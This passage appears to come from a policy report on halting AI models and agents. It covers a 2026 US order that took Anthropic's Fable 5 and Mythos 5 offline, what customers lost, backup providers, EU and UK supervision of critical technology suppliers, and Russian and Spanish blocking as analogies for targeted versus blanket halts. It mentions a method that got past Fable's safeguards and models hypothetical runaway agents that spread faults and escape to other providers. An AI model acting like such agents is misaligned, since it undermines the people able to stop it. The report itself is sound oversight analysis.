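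Later tests supported the company's technical argument. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the government had overreacted. Kessler told Congress that assessing models is the job of CAISI, a Commerce Department centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

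### Why the order stopped everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time and the order took effect immediately.

Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered a French engineer in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

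A narrower order might have been workable. The order covered foreigners of every nationality. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the main regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. An order limited to those countries might have changed little for other customers, but it would not have satisfied officials who thought the safeguards were inadequate.

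*Total Recall*, by the research company Forrester, argues that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already collected its customers' citizenship details. But companies that resell the models, and businesses that use them, would have needed to run the same checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that requests also reach a model through other firms' software, including agents. When a shop's agent asks a model whether to buy coffee, there may be no person making the request, so Anthropic might have to ask who owns the shop, who set up the agent and who reads its reports.

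The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Restricting access by organisation was much easier than restricting it by nationality, since a company normally knows which organisations it supplies but not the nationality of everyone who works there.

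A provider can carry out a targeted halt quickly only if the order identifies users by something the provider already records. An order to cut off "purchasing agents" could fail in the same way as the order about foreigners. The provider sees an account and a stream of requests, and it may not know whether the answers go to a person, a purchasing program or a hospital's booking system.

Missing identity checks may not be the whole explanation. Officials had first demanded that both models come down completely, so they may not have minded when a narrower order had the same effect. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) say the order was blunt partly because the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and partly because it had a poor relationship with Anthropic.

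### What customers lost

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers found automated work frozen partway through, and companies hurried to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Long tasks were especially vulnerable to interruption. Google Cloud advertises Fable for agents that work for days and delegate parts of a job to other agents, so a task that began on release day could have been running for three days when the model became unavailable.

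The effect also depended on how people used the model. Claude Marketplaces, a site that follows Anthropic's products, reported that new sessions would open with another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable by name would receive errors. Someone typing a question could carry on with a somewhat weaker model, but an unattended program might have done nothing until somebody checked it, possibly not before Monday.

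Security teams lost Mythos while they were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Their complaint can be consistent with Anthropic's point that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, because those flaws were simple and Mythos's advantage is in finding harder ones. But the more defenders lost without Mythos, the more reason the government had to worry about someone getting past Fable's safeguards.

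The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so users still faced some disruption after service resumed.

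Anthropic may have lost some business for longer. The Chinese company Zhipu released a new model the day after the withdrawal, and developers and businesses in many countries began to reconsider their dependence on American technology, according to Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. It is hard to tell how many switched.

### Why a later halt could do more damage

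The harm was probably small for a halt that lasted more than 430 hours. Fable was three days old, and Forrester says most large companies had not yet meaningfully built it into their products. The systems they had used a week earlier ran on other models, which Anthropic kept running. In the loss formula, both the value of the stopped work and the share of urgent work that nobody could move elsewhere were low.

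The same order a year later could have been far more disruptive. Google Cloud says it will not retire Fable before 8 June 2027, so customers had good reason to build systems around it. Anthropic retired two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, on 15 June, while Fable was still unavailable. Programs that still requested them would also have received errors, but their owners had been able to plan for that date, as customers usually can when a model is retired.

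Halting the whole company would also have removed Opus 4.8. Customers who went back to an older Claude model in June would instead have all needed a new supplier at the same time.

### What accidental failures add

Accidental failures can be much shorter. On 17 July 2026, some users could not select Fable for 71 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). After the fix, Anthropic said that Fable was available again "without usage credits", which suggests that the fault was in customers' plans or billing rather than the model. Most businesses can wait out a failure like this. The June withdrawal lasted at least 360 times as long, so a business that had prepared only for ordinary outages would have had no plan for most of it.

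Infrastructure is the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). An accidental network or data-centre failure can easily take down several of a company's models together, whereas the June order applied to two models and not the others. The order may therefore have made customers too confident in keeping a second model from the same company as their backup.

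The table shows how three kinds of backup would probably fare.

| Backup | Order against one model | Halt of the whole provider | Failure of the provider's cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | Available | Unavailable | Probably unavailable |
| A model from another company | Available | Available, if it has room | Available, unless it uses the same region |
| A model on the customer's own machines | Available | Available | Available, if the machines are elsewhere |

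A model on the customer's own machines looks best in the table, and Forrester recommends exploring this option, but somebody has to maintain it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people running open-source models, which anyone can download. It found that the main difficulties came from the complicated software, settings and equipment around the models rather than the models themselves. A backup that a business installs and then ignores for a year may not start when it is needed.

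### Switching to another model

Some software already switches models automatically. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can change to a fallback model when the first one is overloaded or unavailable, according to documentation cited in *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese user's analysis. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, also recommends automatic switching as a quick way to recover. However, the rest of the system must also be able to use the second model's answer.

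Even models from the same company can accept different settings. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, returns an error if a program changes settings such as "temperature", which controls how varied the model's answers are. A program that relies on changing those settings would fail on its first request to Sonnet 5, so the problem is easy to notice, and it is usually easy to fix.

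Differences in behaviour are harder to catch. Forrester warns that using several models takes engineering and design work because they don't behave alike. Suppose the shop's ordering program expects quantities in cases, but the backup model gives them in bags. The request is in the correct format, so the program accepts it, and the shop receives 24 cases of coffee instead of 24 bags. The owner would need to test the backup on a few weeks of past orders and compare the results before trusting it with a payment card.

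A company may not be allowed to switch models even when the switch would otherwise work. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advises companies to check their data rules, promises to customers, testing procedures and industry regulations before sending work to another model. A clinic's contracts, for example, might allow only one provider to receive patients' notes. Terms can also differ between one company's models. Anthropic changed its policy for Fable to require keeping customer data for 30 days. A clinic that left these checks until a halt might keep its agent offline for days even though a suitable model was available.

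A fallback model can also keep a faulty agent running through a halt, as an automatic backup in another cloud region can. Greenberg Traurig suggests recording when access to a model stopped and which model replaced it, which would at least help investigators find agents that had switched models.

### Whether rivals would have room

A large halt might send rival providers more work than they can handle. Anthropic's computing capacity was already limited in ordinary conditions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the company's original plan to remove Fable from its subscriptions to concerns about capacity. Android Authority (2026) reported that an Anthropic engineer said in July that Fable would return to standard plans when "capacity allows". During the June suspension, Anthropic could presumably use the machines that had been running Fable to serve more people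 with Opus 4.8. If an authority halted the whole company, those machines would sit idle while its customers added to the load on other companies' machines.

Suppose four equally large providers each use 80% of their capacity, and an authority halts one. The other three have enough spare capacity for 75% of its work. If all four had been using 90%, the other three could take on only a third. This assumes that the models are interchangeable and that no provider keeps capacity in reserve, so the real share could be lower.

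A third might be just enough for the urgent work, which was 30% of the total in the earlier example. But the rivals would have to serve that work first, and they usually can't tell a clinic's request from one to summarise old meeting notes. If they accepted requests in the order they arrived, some urgent work would fail while less important work went through. The rivals' own customers would also face delays, even though their provider hadn't been halted. A clinic could reduce the risk of its requests failing by paying a second provider to reserve capacity for it, but it would have to do so before the halt.

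## What financial supervisors already require of critical technology providers

EU law requires banks to plan for losing any technology supplier that their important work depends on, whereas a clinic can decide for itself whether to arrange a second model provider. The EU and the UK also directly supervise critical third parties, which are technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules are meant to keep services running, but they also define when a supervisor may cut banks off from one of these suppliers.

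### Who comes under supervision

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, the act's chapter on suppliers, requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. To designate critical providers, the EU's three financial authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, first collected data from these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

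The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, then requires supervisors to consider how badly a large failure of a supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, how far they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Indirect reliance also counts, so if fifty banks buy fraud-detection software from different companies and all of it runs on one AI model, the model's provider could qualify as critical without having a contract with any bank.

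The authorities designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025, the same day as Cloudflare's worldwide failure. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms.

In the UK, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it thinks a failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* explains that the process will usually start with a recommendation from a regulator. The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical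 Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

No specialist AI developer is on the UK list, and Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the EU list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such companies would probably meet the EU criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. There is no timetable, but DORA lets a supplier apply for designation and gives the authorities six months to decide.

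Supervisors may already oversee some models indirectly, through the cloud companies that resell them. AWS, which offered Fable, is on both the UK and EU lists. But the UK regime deals mainly with services whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the EU regime focuses on services that support critical or important functions. A model that bank staff use to summarise meetings would probably fall outside both.

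### What banks and providers have to prepare

Most of DORA's duties fall on financial firms and apply whether or not the authorities have designated the supplier as critical. A bank that uses Claude to check loan applications has to record the contract even though Anthropic isn't a critical third party. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the bank must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

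The bank also needs an exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or giving its customers a worse service. It has to identify alternatives, work out how to move its data to another company or back in-house, and test the plan. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

This makes substitution a legal duty, but each bank plans for itself. A hundred banks could each have a sound plan to move to the same second provider, which might have room for only ten of them. Supervisors would have to compare the plans to notice the shortfall.

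DORA also handles incidents and testing largely through contracts. The supplier must warn the bank of anything that could seriously affect a critical service and test its own contingency plans. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, financial firms also carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks by specialists) at least every three years. Suppliers of critical services must cooperate with these tests.

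The UK places more of the work on the provider. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued identical rules. The Bank of England (2024) version gives a newly designated company twelve months to map the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service, and how they depend on one another. A thorough map might have revealed Redshift's dependence on Northern Virginia.

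Within the same twelve months, the provider must write an incident playbook and rehearse it with a representative sample of its financial customers, then repeat the rehearsal at least every two years. It must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service and regularly test whether it could stay within that level in severe but plausible conditions. The provider also needs arrangements for the end of a service, whatever the reason, so that it can wind the service down in an orderly way, transfer it where possible and return customers' data.

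When a serious incident happens, the provider must report it to the regulators and the affected firms "as soon as is practicable". The first report has to estimate how long recovery will take. This may be the most useful requirement in the rules for anyone estimating the cost of a halt, since that cost depends heavily on how long the halt lasts.

The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), a policy statement on the UK rules issued with the other two regulators, says providers wanted to rely on their existing tests and certificates, while banks wanted more information and accountability. The regulators partly accommodated both. They dropped an expectation that the level of disruption a provider considers tolerable should, where possible, be compatible with its customers' limits. A cloud company could therefore decide that eight hours offline is tolerable when a bank that depends on it has allowed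 for four. However, the company has to tell the bank its figure, so the bank can at least plan for the gap.

### What a supervisor can order

The two regimes differ most in what they let a supervisor do to a provider.

| Power | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information and investigate | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the provider how to run its service | Recommendations only | Binding directions |
| Ban the provider from supplying financial firms | No | Yes, if it has broken the rules |
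| Make financial firms stop using the service | Yes, as a last resort | Yes, if the provider has broken the rules |
| Harm to consider before making them stop | Disruption to each firm's business | Any threat to the financial system |

In the EU, one of the three financial supervisory authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical technology provider. It can inspect premises and recommend changes, such as different security measures or less subcontracting. The provider then has 60 days to agree or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer can normally do little more to the provider than publicise the refusal.

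The overseer can impose daily fines, but only on a provider that withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on what it has done about a recommendation. Each daily fine can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, and the fines can continue for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year could be fined up to €1 million a day, or about €182 million in total, which is only 0.5% of its annual turnover.

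Only the authorities that supervise the banks can stop the service. They can do this by ordering a bank to suspend all or part of its use until the provider has dealt with the risks and, if necessary, to end the contract. The provider can carry on serving everyone else.

The law requires the authority to consider whether a suspension would threaten the continuity of the bank's business despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption. The authority must also give the bank enough time to use its exit plan. The overseer first has to make a recommendation, and the provider gets 30 days to comment on a draft. The whole process would take weeks at best and probably months.

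DORA also contains one ban that involves no such assessment. If a designated provider from outside the EU doesn't set up a subsidiary there within twelve months, financial firms may no longer use it. The long notice reduces the danger, since banks could spend the year moving to other providers.

UK regulators can act much faster. They can direct a critical third party to do, or stop doing, anything if this seems "necessary or expedient" for one of their objectives, such as financial stability. The direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. As worded, this power could cover an order to suspend a service, although a financial regulator would need a financial reason to use it.

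The Act also makes a provider immune from claims for damages when it follows a direction meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, unless the provider acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. This removes one reason for a provider to hesitate, but customers may have to bear losses they could otherwise have recovered.

The power to ban supply is slower to use than the power to give directions, and has a stricter test. Before banning supply, the regulator must think that the provider has broken a requirement, and must issue a warning notice followed by a decision notice. It must also be satisfied that the ban won't threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The power to give directions has no equivalent test. The regulator must consult the other two regulators and give its reasons, but the section doesn't require it to compare the harm of acting with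 the harm of waiting.

Each harm test could miss something the other would catch. Suppose a ban would stop a small payment company from delivering 20,000 people's wages for a week. The UK's test might allow this because the financial system would survive, whereas an EU authority would have to consider the company's ability to keep operating. But the EU's test covers one firm at a time, so fifty authorities could make decisions that each look reasonable but together send fifty banks to the same overloaded alternative.

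US rules are narrower than the EU's or the UK's. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it does not create a similar system for designating critical providers. A 2021 rule requires service providers to notify their bank customers as soon as possible when an incident is likely to materially disrupt covered services for four hours or more.

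### How the regimes have performed

Neither the EU nor the UK had designated any critical provider when AWS failed in October 2025. The EU published its list a month later. The UK rules had been in force since January, and MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms designated* reports that they would reach their first anniversary without a designation despite lawmakers' warnings. The Treasury told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that it expected to make the first designations within twelve months, according to Mondaq, and it made them after eight months.

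FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the committee recommended designating both AI and cloud providers. The Treasury has so far designated cloud providers but no AI providers. It says it expects the total number of designations to remain small because the regime should cover only the most systemic services.

The fault at Google's London region in October 2026 affected British banks three months after Google Cloud became a critical third party, making it an early test of the rules. It provides little evidence of whether the duties to map dependencies and rehearse a playbook work, because Google had until July 2027 to complete both. Outsiders may not learn much from the incident reports either, because the rules require providers to send them only to regulators and affected firms.

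The available statistics show why supervisors care about suppliers, but not whether supervision helps. Third parties caused a third of ICT failures, according to coverage of the first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The share was lower, about one in five, for cyber incidents at euro area banks (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). The two figures cover different firms and types of incident, so the difference doesn't show that things improved between June and November.

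Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that DORA could give EU regulators only limited control over cloud providers based abroad, even though its third-party list includes some European subsidiaries. The legal text supports this concern, because an overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the other country's authorities don't object. Otherwise it has to work from the documents available. Cooperation may help a little. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes an agreement with the EU authorities on overseeing these companies.

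A lack of resources may also limit oversight. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU authorities' oversight staff at about 30, fewer than two for each designated company, though national regulators also supply people for the examination teams. UK regulators are still consulting, until 19 January 2027, on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

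### What a regime for AI agents could borrow

The register is probably the most useful part to copy. If businesses recorded which model, cloud region and payment rail each of their agents used, an authority could see before a halt how many agents would stop together and how many shared a fallback. But financial registers list contracts, and an agent can start using a new tool without a new contract, so a register of agents would need to update automatically, perhaps from records of their network connections.

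The larger difficulty is choosing which providers to cover. Both regimes select providers by how much damage their failure would do, so they cover companies that many banks rely on. A small company that hardly anyone depends on would probably never qualify, but it could run agents capable of serious harm, and an authority might need to stop it within minutes. A regime for agents would have to assess separately how much damage a provider could do by continuing to operate.

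Exit plans would also need to work at much shorter notice. DORA's transition period depends on the old supplier being able to keep working safely while its customer moves. Anthropic had only 90 minutes' notice in June 2026, and an authority facing runaway agents might allow less. Businesses would need a second plan for the first few hours, before any replacement was ready.

The required tests mostly cover whether a provider can stay online. A provider of agents should also have to show that it can stop one customer's agents without stopping everyone's, and say how long this takes and what happens to payments the stopped agents have already requested. The UK's duty to arrange for the orderly end of a service comes closest, but it concerns handing the service over rather than containing something dangerous.

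Finally, a financial regulator's test of harm would be too narrow for agents that work in hospitals and shops. DORA partly addresses this. Before the overseer makes a recommendation, the provider may submit evidence of how the recommendation would affect customers outside finance, and the overseer must try to minimise disruption to them. Nobody could wait 30 days for that evidence in an emergency, so providers could prepare it in advance and update it every few months, with a count of the hospitals, emergency services and payroll companies that would lose their agents in a halt.

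## Choosing between a targeted and a blanket halt

An authority that knows how many hospitals and payroll companies rely on a provider's agents still has to decide which agents to stop. An order that is too narrow leaves some of the agents causing the trouble running, while one that is too broad stops many that played no part in it. Internet regulators face the same choice when they try to block one service among many, and researchers have measured two Russian attempts in unusual detail.

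### Blocking Telegram by address

In April 2018, a Moscow court ordered restrictions on access to the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give Russia's security service the keys to its users' messages. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, told internet providers to block the app's numeric addresses. Every packet of data carries the address of the machine it is going to, so a provider can discard packets for listed addresses without examining anything else. This takes little processing, but it often blocks unrelated services that share an address with the target. Telegram rented machines from Amazon and Google, and moved to new addresses when Russia blocked the old ones.

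In a conference talk, *Russia vs. Telegram* (2018), the engineer Leonid Evdokimov reconstructed the first day of Russia's attempt to block Telegram, 16 April. At 11:39 am, Roskomnadzor blocked roughly 8,000 of Telegram's own addresses, with no effect. Just before 6 pm it blocked about half a million of Amazon's addresses, and then added some of Telegram's that it had missed in the morning. By the evening it had blocked 1.8 million addresses, and Telegram still worked for most people. The total reached about 16 million the next day and peaked at 19 million on 22 April. Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues also found about 16 million addresses in copies of the official blocklist (*Decentralized Control*, 2020).

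The blocks disrupted about 34,000 services on Russian domains. Some people couldn't buy film tickets, and a dentist couldn't scan teeth (Meduza, *The damage done*, 2018). Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, but its hotline received more than 46,000 complaints (Ermoshina and Musiani, *The Telegram ban*, 2021). One property company put its losses at about 5 million roubles after ten days.

Ermoshina and Musiani also cite Evdokimov's finding that Telegram was using only 18 of three million blocked Amazon addresses. The blocking never left Telegram without other addresses to use. If it had, blocking unused addresses might have made sense. Telegram's founder said that the app remained available to most Russians (Fortune (2018)), and its Russian audience doubled over the next two years or so. The government lifted the ban in June 2020. The ban also failed because some internet providers ignored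 the order or pretended to comply.

A deputy head of Roskomnadzor complained that Amazon and Google knew which addresses Telegram was renting and could have isolated them. The companies had their own reasons not to help, but he was probably right that their records would have allowed a much narrower block. Similarly, an order to stop particular AI agents would work best if sent to a company that can distinguish them from other agents.

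### Slowing Twitter by name

In March 2021, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter down to try to make it delete posts. This time it used new, centrally controlled equipment inside internet providers' networks. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message usually includes the website's name in readable form. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) found in *Throttling Twitter* that the equipment looked for Twitter's names in this message and slowed matching connections by discarding data above 130 to 150 kilobits per second. At that speed, their 383-kilobyte test image would take over 20 seconds to load.

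One of those names was t.co, which Twitter uses to shorten links. The rule matched these four characters anywhere in a name, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. An internet user publicly identified the mistake on the first day, and Roskomnadzor corrected it after just over 24 hours. A similarly loose rule for twitter.com lasted until April. Techdirt's *Russia Ramps Up Censorship Beef With Twitter Using Deep Packet Inspection Tech* (2021) cites measurements showing that traffic to the state telecoms company fell by as much as 24% on the first day. The rule may have caused the drop, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

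After the t.co correction, the filter was much more precise. Xue and colleagues tested the 100,000 most popular domains and found that it slowed only t.co and twitter.com. The slowdown also affected many users. Volunteers recorded 34,016 slow connections to Twitter from 401 Russian networks. By mid-May, Twitter had removed 91% of the posts that Roskomnadzor wanted deleted, and the regulator stopped slowing it on landlines.

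The Twitter case is only partly encouraging for halting AI agents. Twitter wanted to keep its Russian users and kept using the same names, but a determined user could still defeat the filter by splitting the first message across several packets. A filter for runaway agents would need to rely on something they can't easily change, such as the account billed for the model, instead of a name they give themselves.

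Russia has since used both narrow and broad measures more heavily. It slowed Twitter again after invading Ukraine in February 2022 and blocked it completely by 4 March, according to *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) by OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026) says that Telegram stopped working without a VPN at the start of April 2026, so the second attempt to block it has been more effective than the first. Broader cuts to mobile internet have left Russians using cash and paper maps (The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026)). Even after the authorities eased some of the cuts, people had serious difficulty reaching most websites, according to the press freedom group IPI.

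Reporting collateral blocking has also become riskier. In August 2026, a Moscow court fined the owners of two Telegram news channels for posts that blamed a banking outage on wrongly blocked addresses, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Суд в Москве оштрафовал два телеграм-канала за посты о вине РКН*. The cause of the outage is unclear. But a mistake like the t.co rule is likely to last longer than a day if people are afraid to report it.

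### Spain's football blocks

Democracies make similar mistakes. In December 2024, a Barcelona court ordered internet providers to block IP addresses that pirates used to stream matches from LaLiga, Spain's top football league. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* examined the blocks from January to June 2026. About 6% of the 9.2 million domains it checked (554,507) were behind a blocked address at least once. Blocking just 4 to 20 addresses often affected more than 400,000 domains in a single hour.

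The number of unrelated websites blocked depended mostly on which provider the pirates used. Cloudflare puts many customers behind the same address and tells them apart by website name. Its 2,218 blocked addresses carried 501,305 domains, an average of 226 each. Amazon usually gives customers their own addresses, and its 4,286 main blocked addresses averaged fewer than three domains each. Similarly, if a software company runs thousands of customers' agents through one account at a model provider, suspending that account to stop one agent also stops all the others.

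The number of domains is a poor measure of the harm, though. The list includes the Australian Senate's site, which few people in Spain need, but TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams* reports that the blocks have also hit payment platforms. Some domains on the list may have stayed reachable through a second address, but OONI probably missed many blocks because it could detect only those on addresses its volunteers tested.

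In 2023, an EU agency advised that blocks on pirated live events be limited to the event itself and exclude addresses known to host many sites. Spain's internet providers have mostly limited blocks to match times but have also blocked shared addresses. Vodafone told the owner of one affected website that there was no effective way to prevent collateral damage or to tell users the real reason for a block (Insider Sport (2026)).

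LaLiga says piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year, and a coalition of sports bodies calls it an "existential threat to sport itself", according to News Media Coalition's *Spain’s Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy*. If the blocks prevented much of that loss, they might be worth some disruption. But OONI didn't measure how many pirate streams survived, and pirates can move to new addresses, as Telegram did. The coinerella blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad* says the court order listed 123 addresses and let the applicants add successors at their own discretion. LaLiga's president now puts the number of blocked addresses at up to 3,000. The blocks have continued into the new season, and Cloudflare has appealed to Spain's Constitutional Court.

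A faster procedure would leave even less time to check for bystanders. Italy requires internet providers to block reported addresses within 30 minutes, and its system has disrupted services such as Google Drive, according to Prado's *Collateral Damage in Italy's Piracy Shield*.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose 1,000,000 AI agents use a service and 500 of them are runaways. Engineers have a filter that catches 90% of the runaways and wrongly flags 1% of the other agents.

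| Halt | Runaways stopped | Runaways missed | Bystanders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, using the filter | 450 | 50 | 9,995 |
| Blanket | 500 | 0 | 999,500 |

Even this fairly good filter stops 22 bystanders for every runaway, because there are so many more of them. But a blanket halt would stop another 989,505 bystanders to catch the last 50 runaways, or about 19,800 for each one. In general:

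Extra bystanders per extra runaway = bystanders × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (runaways × (1 − detection rate))

The blanket halt is the better choice only if leaving one runaway running does more harm than stopping this many bystanders. Suppose that stopping a bystander costs $5 on average and that each missed runaway does $20,000 of damage. Missing one runaway then does as much harm as stopping 4,000 bystanders, so the filter is clearly the better choice. The table changes one assumption at a time.

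| Assumption | Extra bystanders per extra runaway | Cost of targeted halt | Cost of blanket halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19,790 | $1.05m | $5.00m |
| Filter wrongly flags 20% of bystanders | 15,992 | $2.00m | $5.00m |
| Filter catches only 50% of runaways | 3,958 | $5.05m | $5.00m |
| 5,000 agents are runaway | 1,970 | $10.05m | $4.98m |
| Each missed runaway does $200,000 of damage | 19,790 | $10.05m | $5.00m |

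The blanket halt is the better choice in the last three rows, though only narrowly when the filter catches half the runaways. With the other assumptions unchanged, it is also better if there are more than about 2,470 runaways, or if each does more than about $99,000 of damage.

A targeted halt is still much cheaper than stopping everyone even if it wrongly flags 20% of bystanders, which nearly doubles its cost. The false-alarm rate matters more when the alternative is to do nothing. If each runaway did only $2,000 of damage, a filter with a 20% false-alarm rate would prevent $900,000 of damage but cost about $1 million in stopped bystanders.

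The authority would have to guess most of these inputs. Engineers could measure a filter's error rates on past incidents, but the next failure may look different. The $5 average is also too low for the few agents whose work is urgent, which is one reason to combine either kind of halt with a whitelist.

### When a broad halt makes sense

Sometimes nobody can tell which agents are responsible, just as Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A filter is then no better than choosing agents at random. In the example, it would stop 1,999 bystanders for each runaway, whether it stopped 1% of the agents or all of them. Stopping only half the agents would therefore make little sense. If a halt is worth its cost, the authority should stop every agent. In the example it is worth it, because a blanket halt would cost about $5 million and prevent $10 million of damage.

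A broad halt can also be the better choice when a fault spreads quickly. Suppose the fault passes from agent to agent and the number of runaways doubles every ten minutes. If engineers need an hour to build the filter, the original 500 runaways will have become 32,000 by the time it is ready. Even if the filter were available at the start, the 50 agents it missed could grow back to 500 in about 33 minutes, provided the new runaways shared whatever hid the first 50.

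An authority in this position could halt all agents for an hour, build the filter in that time, and then let most of them resume. This would spare bystanders many of the losses of a longer halt, but they would still have to restart their agents. The halt would also need a firm time limit, because the authority might otherwise keep extending it, perhaps to a week, while trying to improve the filter.

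The third argument for breadth is displacement, since runaway agents might switch to a provider that is still open. As with the bank closures, a broad halt prevents this only if it covers the providers they would switch to. Suppose 20% of the runaways escape to another provider under either kind of halt. The filter then stops 360 and the blanket halt stops 400, only 40 more. The blanket halt still affects the same 989,505 extra bystanders, or about 24,700 for each additional runaway stopped. To stop the runaways that escape, the authority would have to close the other providers too, which would add their customers to the bystanders.

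### Measures short of a halt

The authority can often restrict an agent without stopping it. The partial measures below resemble the lower steps of the tiered circuit breaker proposed for agent markets. The authority can apply them to flagged agents, or to all agents when nobody knows which ones are at fault.

| Measure | What a shop's agent can still do | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Order coffee, more slowly | A single very harmful action |
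| Spending cap | Place ordinary orders | Harm that costs no money, such as deleting files |
| Disabling one function, such as paying new suppliers | Buy from its usual wholesalers | Misuse of the remaining functions |
| Human approval | Anything a person has time to check | Harmful requests that look normal |

A rate limit can slow the spread of a fault. If runaway agents spread the fault through messages, halving the rate at which agents can send them might stretch the doubling time from ten minutes to twenty. After an hour, there would then be 4,000 runaways instead of 32,000, and engineers would have more time to find the cause.

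A spending cap works even when nobody can identify the runaway agents. If a payment company limits every agent to $100 a day, 500 runaway agents can spend at most $50,000 a day. If 3% of the other agents need to spend more than $100 in a day, the cap interrupts about 30,000 of them, while a blanket halt would interrupt all 999,500. The limit has to apply to the agent's owner, not just to one account, or an agent that can open new accounts will get a new allowance each time.

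Disabling one function is more precise than a blanket halt only if the other functions don't depend on it. Roskomnadzor said it was slowing only Twitter's audio, video and images, but Xue and colleagues found that one of the slowed domains also supplied code the whole site needed to work. Blocking an AI agent's payments to new suppliers could cause similar trouble for a shop if its usual wholesaler has just changed banks and the software treats the new account as a new supplier. Testing the switch-off beforehand could reveal such problems.

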